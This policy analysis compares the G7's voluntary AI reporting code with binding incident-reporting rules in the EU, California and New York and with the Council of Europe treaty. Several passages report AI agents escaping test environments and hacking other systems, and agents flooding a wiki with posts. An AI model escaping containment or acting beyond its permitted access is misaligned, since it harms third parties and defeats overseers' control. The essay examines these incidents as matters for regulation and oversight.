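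A dispute over access to American models overshadowed the Evian summit of 15 to 17 June 2026. Days earlier, the US government had cited national security and told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by shutting down two models worldwide. At Evian, the leaders met the heads of several AI companies and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks of AI, and a cyber expert group to share more information. It placed no duty on developers and did not mention HAIP.

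### CAIDP's four requests a year later

The G7 did not take up CAIDP's request on the Framework Convention. Neither the leaders nor the ministers mentioned the treaty in their texts from Kananaskis, Montréal, Paris and Evian. Each country can still decide for itself to ratify it, but the leaders did not encourage one another to do so.

CAIDP got a small part of what it wanted on red lines. In a separate call at Evian on protecting minors online, the G7 leaders described the prohibition of child sexual abuse material, grooming and sexual extortion as "a non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI. This is firmer than anything in the code and names specific abuses. However, the leaders tied their commitment to national circumstances and legal frameworks, and they banned certain content and conduct without ruling out any kind of AI system. They did not mention mass biometric surveillance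 or the scoring of citizens. Bitter credits the leaders with unanimously agreeing on common standards for assessing AI models, but the wording comes from the same call. There, the leaders were discussing minors' safety and wrote only that policymaking "benefits from" such standards.

None of these texts includes the termination obligation. The American order to Anthropic shows that a government can get a company to withdraw a model within days. But the US government acted to keep the technology from foreigners, whereas CAIDP is concerned about a loss of human control.

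CAIDP's third request was for standards of transparency, contestability and human oversight. The G7 partly met the request on transparency, through voluntary reports and a promise at Kananaskis to promote transparency and accountability when governments use AI. The Montréal ministers used the word "contestability" to describe digital markets that new competitors can enter. Neither the ministers nor the leaders gave people a right to challenge an AI system's decision or have a person review it.

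The leaders also did not adopt the data protection authorities' recommendations, although some of their aims overlap. Two days after the Kananaskis statement, the authorities argued that considering privacy from design to deployment helps organisations innovate (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025). The Montréal ministers promoted privacy-enhancing technologies, and the leaders at Evian called for online services for minors that preserve privacy by default, but they set no enforceable standard for either.

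By then CAIDP had widened its requests. In February 2026 it asked the French presidency for mandatory human rights impact assessments and for rules on government purchases of AI, with enforceable safeguards and a way to terminate systems that pose unacceptable risks. The Paris ministers recognised that procurement guidelines could make the public sector more transparent and accountable, but did not include the safeguards or a way to terminate systems.

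## What reporting has achieved and what binding rules would add

Defenders of the voluntary code expect companies to behave better if they publish reports. CAIDP expects law to protect people where reporting cannot. There is now some evidence on both views, because companies have filed two rounds of reports and enforceable rules for advanced AI apply in the European Union and California.

### Who has reported

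The OECD's public list shows 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026, the latest dated 19 November. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years. Google probably did too, since the OECD (2025) named it among the first reporters and each round on the list includes an unnamed American entry. Amazon reported in October 2025 and pledged to file under version 2.0, but has not done so. Mistral AI made the same pledge but has never filed. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI do not appear in either round. No Chinese developer appears either, because China does not meet the OECD's conditions for taking part.

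Many organisations that pledged to report have not yet done so. Of the roughly 55 that the OECD listed in May 2026 as committed to version 2.0, about 20 appear in the 2026 round. More may report, because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next review from 1 September to 15 January 2027. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, have not reported again, and their last reports are more than a year old. The OECD could remove them from its listing for this, but they have not broken any law.

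### What the answers contain

The OECD's main study of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covers the 20 organisations that had filed by then. A summary on the OECD's website, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes widely varying practices. Larger technology firms had more advanced methods for evaluating risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Consumer-facing companies published model or system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limits, while suppliers to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical markers.

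An outsider can learn from this which practices are common, but it is much harder to learn how well any one company carries them out. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 first-round reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not clearly separate practices already in place from those still planned. Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere. Brookings, which published the review, receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business, so these criticisms do not come from a group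 hostile to the companies.

Anthropic (2025), for example, does little more in over 30 of its 39 answers than refer the reader to the Transparency Hub, a set of pages on the company's website. The hub may well contain the information, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so someone who follows the link a year later may find different text. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is fuller. It states, for instance, that OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, before launching GPT-4o. These figures measure the effort put into testing, but the reader has to go to the model's system card to learn what the testers found.

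Version 2.0 should make answers easier to compare, but companies have resisted the next step, which is to score them. Researchers from the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Several attendees strongly objected that simple rankings would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. Participants also told the OECD that a ranking could penalise honesty. That concern is valid as long as nobody checks the reports, because a company that admits a weakness would score below one that hides it. But the commercial case for reporting depends on comparison, so independent checks would address the concern better than refusing to compare companies.

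The second round has already produced more precise findings about AI agents. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD. Twenty of those report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents and six do not, a gap that would probably have been hidden in answers to the open questions of version 1.0. Sixteen explain how they deal with agents when managing risk from design to operation, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's email or payments.

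### Has publication changed conduct?

The best evidence that reporting has achieved something comes from the participants. Many of the companies in the Tokyo interviews said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and settle who was responsible for what. That helps because a company can respond faster to a failing model when it knows who is in charge of it. But interviews with willing participants cannot show whether anyone ran an extra safety test or delayed a release because of the scheme. Companies that volunteer to report may also have been more careful than others from the start.

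Sixteen organisations have reported in both rounds, so researchers could look for changes over time, although the OECD rewrote the questions between rounds. Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies could improve their reports by explaining how their governance had changed, whether or not because of the scheme, and by saying which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined.

In a 2025 answer, OpenAI reported that it tested unreleased models in environments that met high security standards, with audit logs, monitoring and access limited to authorised users. In 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google escaped their testing environments, according to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), an article on the OECD's website. OpenAI's answer dealt mostly with who could access the test environment, so the escapes do not prove it false, but a reader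 could not have told from it whether an agent could escape.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a better question, which now lets companies tick boxes for network isolation and limits on outbound internet access during tests, and for controls such as a way to interrupt an agent. This partly addresses a complaint by Jessica Rapson of the G7 Research Group, who wrote in *The G7's Response to AI Governance* (2024) that the G7 recommended security controls without specifying any.

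The G7 Research Group also publishes compliance scores, but these are not evidence on this question. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed a promise by G7 leaders to make AI foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. The members averaged +0.88 on a scale from −1 to +1, which the group converts to 94%. Only France fell short of full marks. A government earned full marks by taking at least four "strong actions", such as funding research or setting up retraining programmes, whether or not these made workplaces more equal. Like the Kananaskis figures, the score covers governments, not companies.

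### One duty in four texts

Incident reporting shows most clearly what enforcement adds, because the code and the new laws all cover it. Under the code, companies have been free to be vague about it. Asked in the 2025 questionnaire whether it shared information about incidents, Anthropic pointed to its hub and to an information-sharing agreement among leading developers. Later that year, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded "No information found" on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic. It did list the company's regular public reports on misuse of its models and its promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones.

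| | Who must report | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, action 4 | Nobody; developers should "work towards" it | No definition | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
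| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

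The laws apply to few companies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher. Both American laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies that the laws cover, however, cannot opt out. Meta files no HAIP reports and declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but the Act's duty still applies to any Meta model above the threshold on the European market.

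Under the European code of practice, after the first report the company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Act itself does not set out these details.

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows the state's attorney general to seek a fine of up to $1 million if a company does not follow its own framework. Action 5 of the G7 code similarly calls for published policies, but it carries no penalty.

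Enforceable duties do not necessarily give the public more information. European incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. California exempts its reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymous annual summary. These laws give officials facts that HAIP does not collect, since the OECD's questionnaire covers how a company handles incidents but does not include a list of them. But a journalist or customer may learn little from either the laws or HAIP.

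A legal definition can also leave out troubling events. The Next Web reports that AI agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident and said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's developers intended. OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen, but the wiki incident did not fit neatly into any of these categories. It would probably also fall outside California's law, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The G7's looser wording could cover more such warning signs, but companies decide for themselves whether to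 report them.

### The Commission and the escaped agents

The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models are now facing their first serious test. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

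The OECD can also ask a HAIP participant for more information, including material it will not publish, but a company that refuses risks only losing its listing. The Commission can fine a company that refuses and can inspect the model itself, powers that make a large difference to a regulator trying to find out why a test environment failed.

It is less certain whether the Act covers these events. Some lawyers argue that the tests fall under its exemption for research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Legislators did not want to regulate every failed prototype, so the exemption makes sense for experiments inside a laboratory, but it fits poorly when an experiment leads to a break-in on someone else's computer.

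The Commission has two replies in the text of the Act. First, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines this as a trial that a developer conducts outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape may not fit that definition. Second, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. This argument is stronger if the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe than if the model had never left the company. If the lawyers are right, the law would be weakest before release, when a developer may know least about what a new model can do. CAIDP's termination obligation would have the same gap if legislators copied the exclusion into it.

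### The Framework Convention

CAIDP prefers the Council of Europe's treaty, which puts duties on states. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to implement principles such as transparency, oversight, accountability, equality and privacy. It must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions that AI systems make or substantially inform, where these significantly affect human rights. It must also ensure that people can complain to a competent authority, and require continuing assessment of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These provisions match much of what CAIDP asked of the G7 on contestability and oversight.

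The treaty is much firmer on public authorities than on companies. A state must apply it to its own agencies and to private firms acting on their behalf. The state must also "address" the risks from all other private activity, including that of most AI developers, but it can choose how. It declares either that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or that it will take "other appropriate measures". Those measures must suit the treaty's purpose, but a government could plausibly argue that supporting a voluntary scheme such as HAIP qualifies. If so, the rejected job applicant would gain a treaty right against a public employer but perhaps nothing new against a private one.

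Each state must also assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it decides for itself whether to impose one. The treaty does not require anyone to shut down a system that people can no longer control. It exempts national defence and lets states leave out activities that protect national security. Like the AI Act, it excludes research on systems not yet available for use, but it covers testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That wording may be better than the AI Act's for dealing with escaped agents.

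A conference of the parties reviews how states carry out the treaty, and each state must have its own oversight body. No international court or regulator can fine a company under the treaty, so it works only through the laws each parliament enacts. It may change little in the EU, where the AI Act already binds companies, but it could add more in Japan or the United States if they chose to apply it fully to the private sector.

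Every G7 country has either signed the treaty itself or, like France, Germany and Italy, is covered by the EU's signature. The United Kingdom, the United States and the EU were among the ten signatories on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, none of the G7 signatories had ratified it and it was not in force. The Council of Europe's online treaty list records any later ratifications.

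### Preparation or delay

Many of the questions companies answer in voluntary reporting resemble duties they will face under EU law, so answering them could help companies prepare. In June 2026 the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and its code of practice. *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an article on the OECD's website, reports that 80% of the questions refer to matters the EU rules cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that has answered it carefully would have some of the evidence a regulator wants, but the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

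The article recommends the scheme mainly to companies that already comply with EU law, which can reuse their evidence for a HAIP report. EU law also appears to have influenced companies in the first round of reporting. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment on the OECD's study for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted how often companies cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. Some of the better practices in the reports may therefore be early effects of binding rules.

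California's law is better evidence that voluntary practice leads to legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks by the end of 2023, and two years later the state made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. But the companies had written theirs before the OECD's questionnaire existed.

There is little sign that HAIP has held legislation back. The EU, California and New York all adopted their laws after the G7 published its code. The effect is harder to judge for governments such as Japan's and the US federal government, which can point to the code as proof that they are acting. Both preferred light regulation before the code appeared, so they might well not have passed stricter laws without it.
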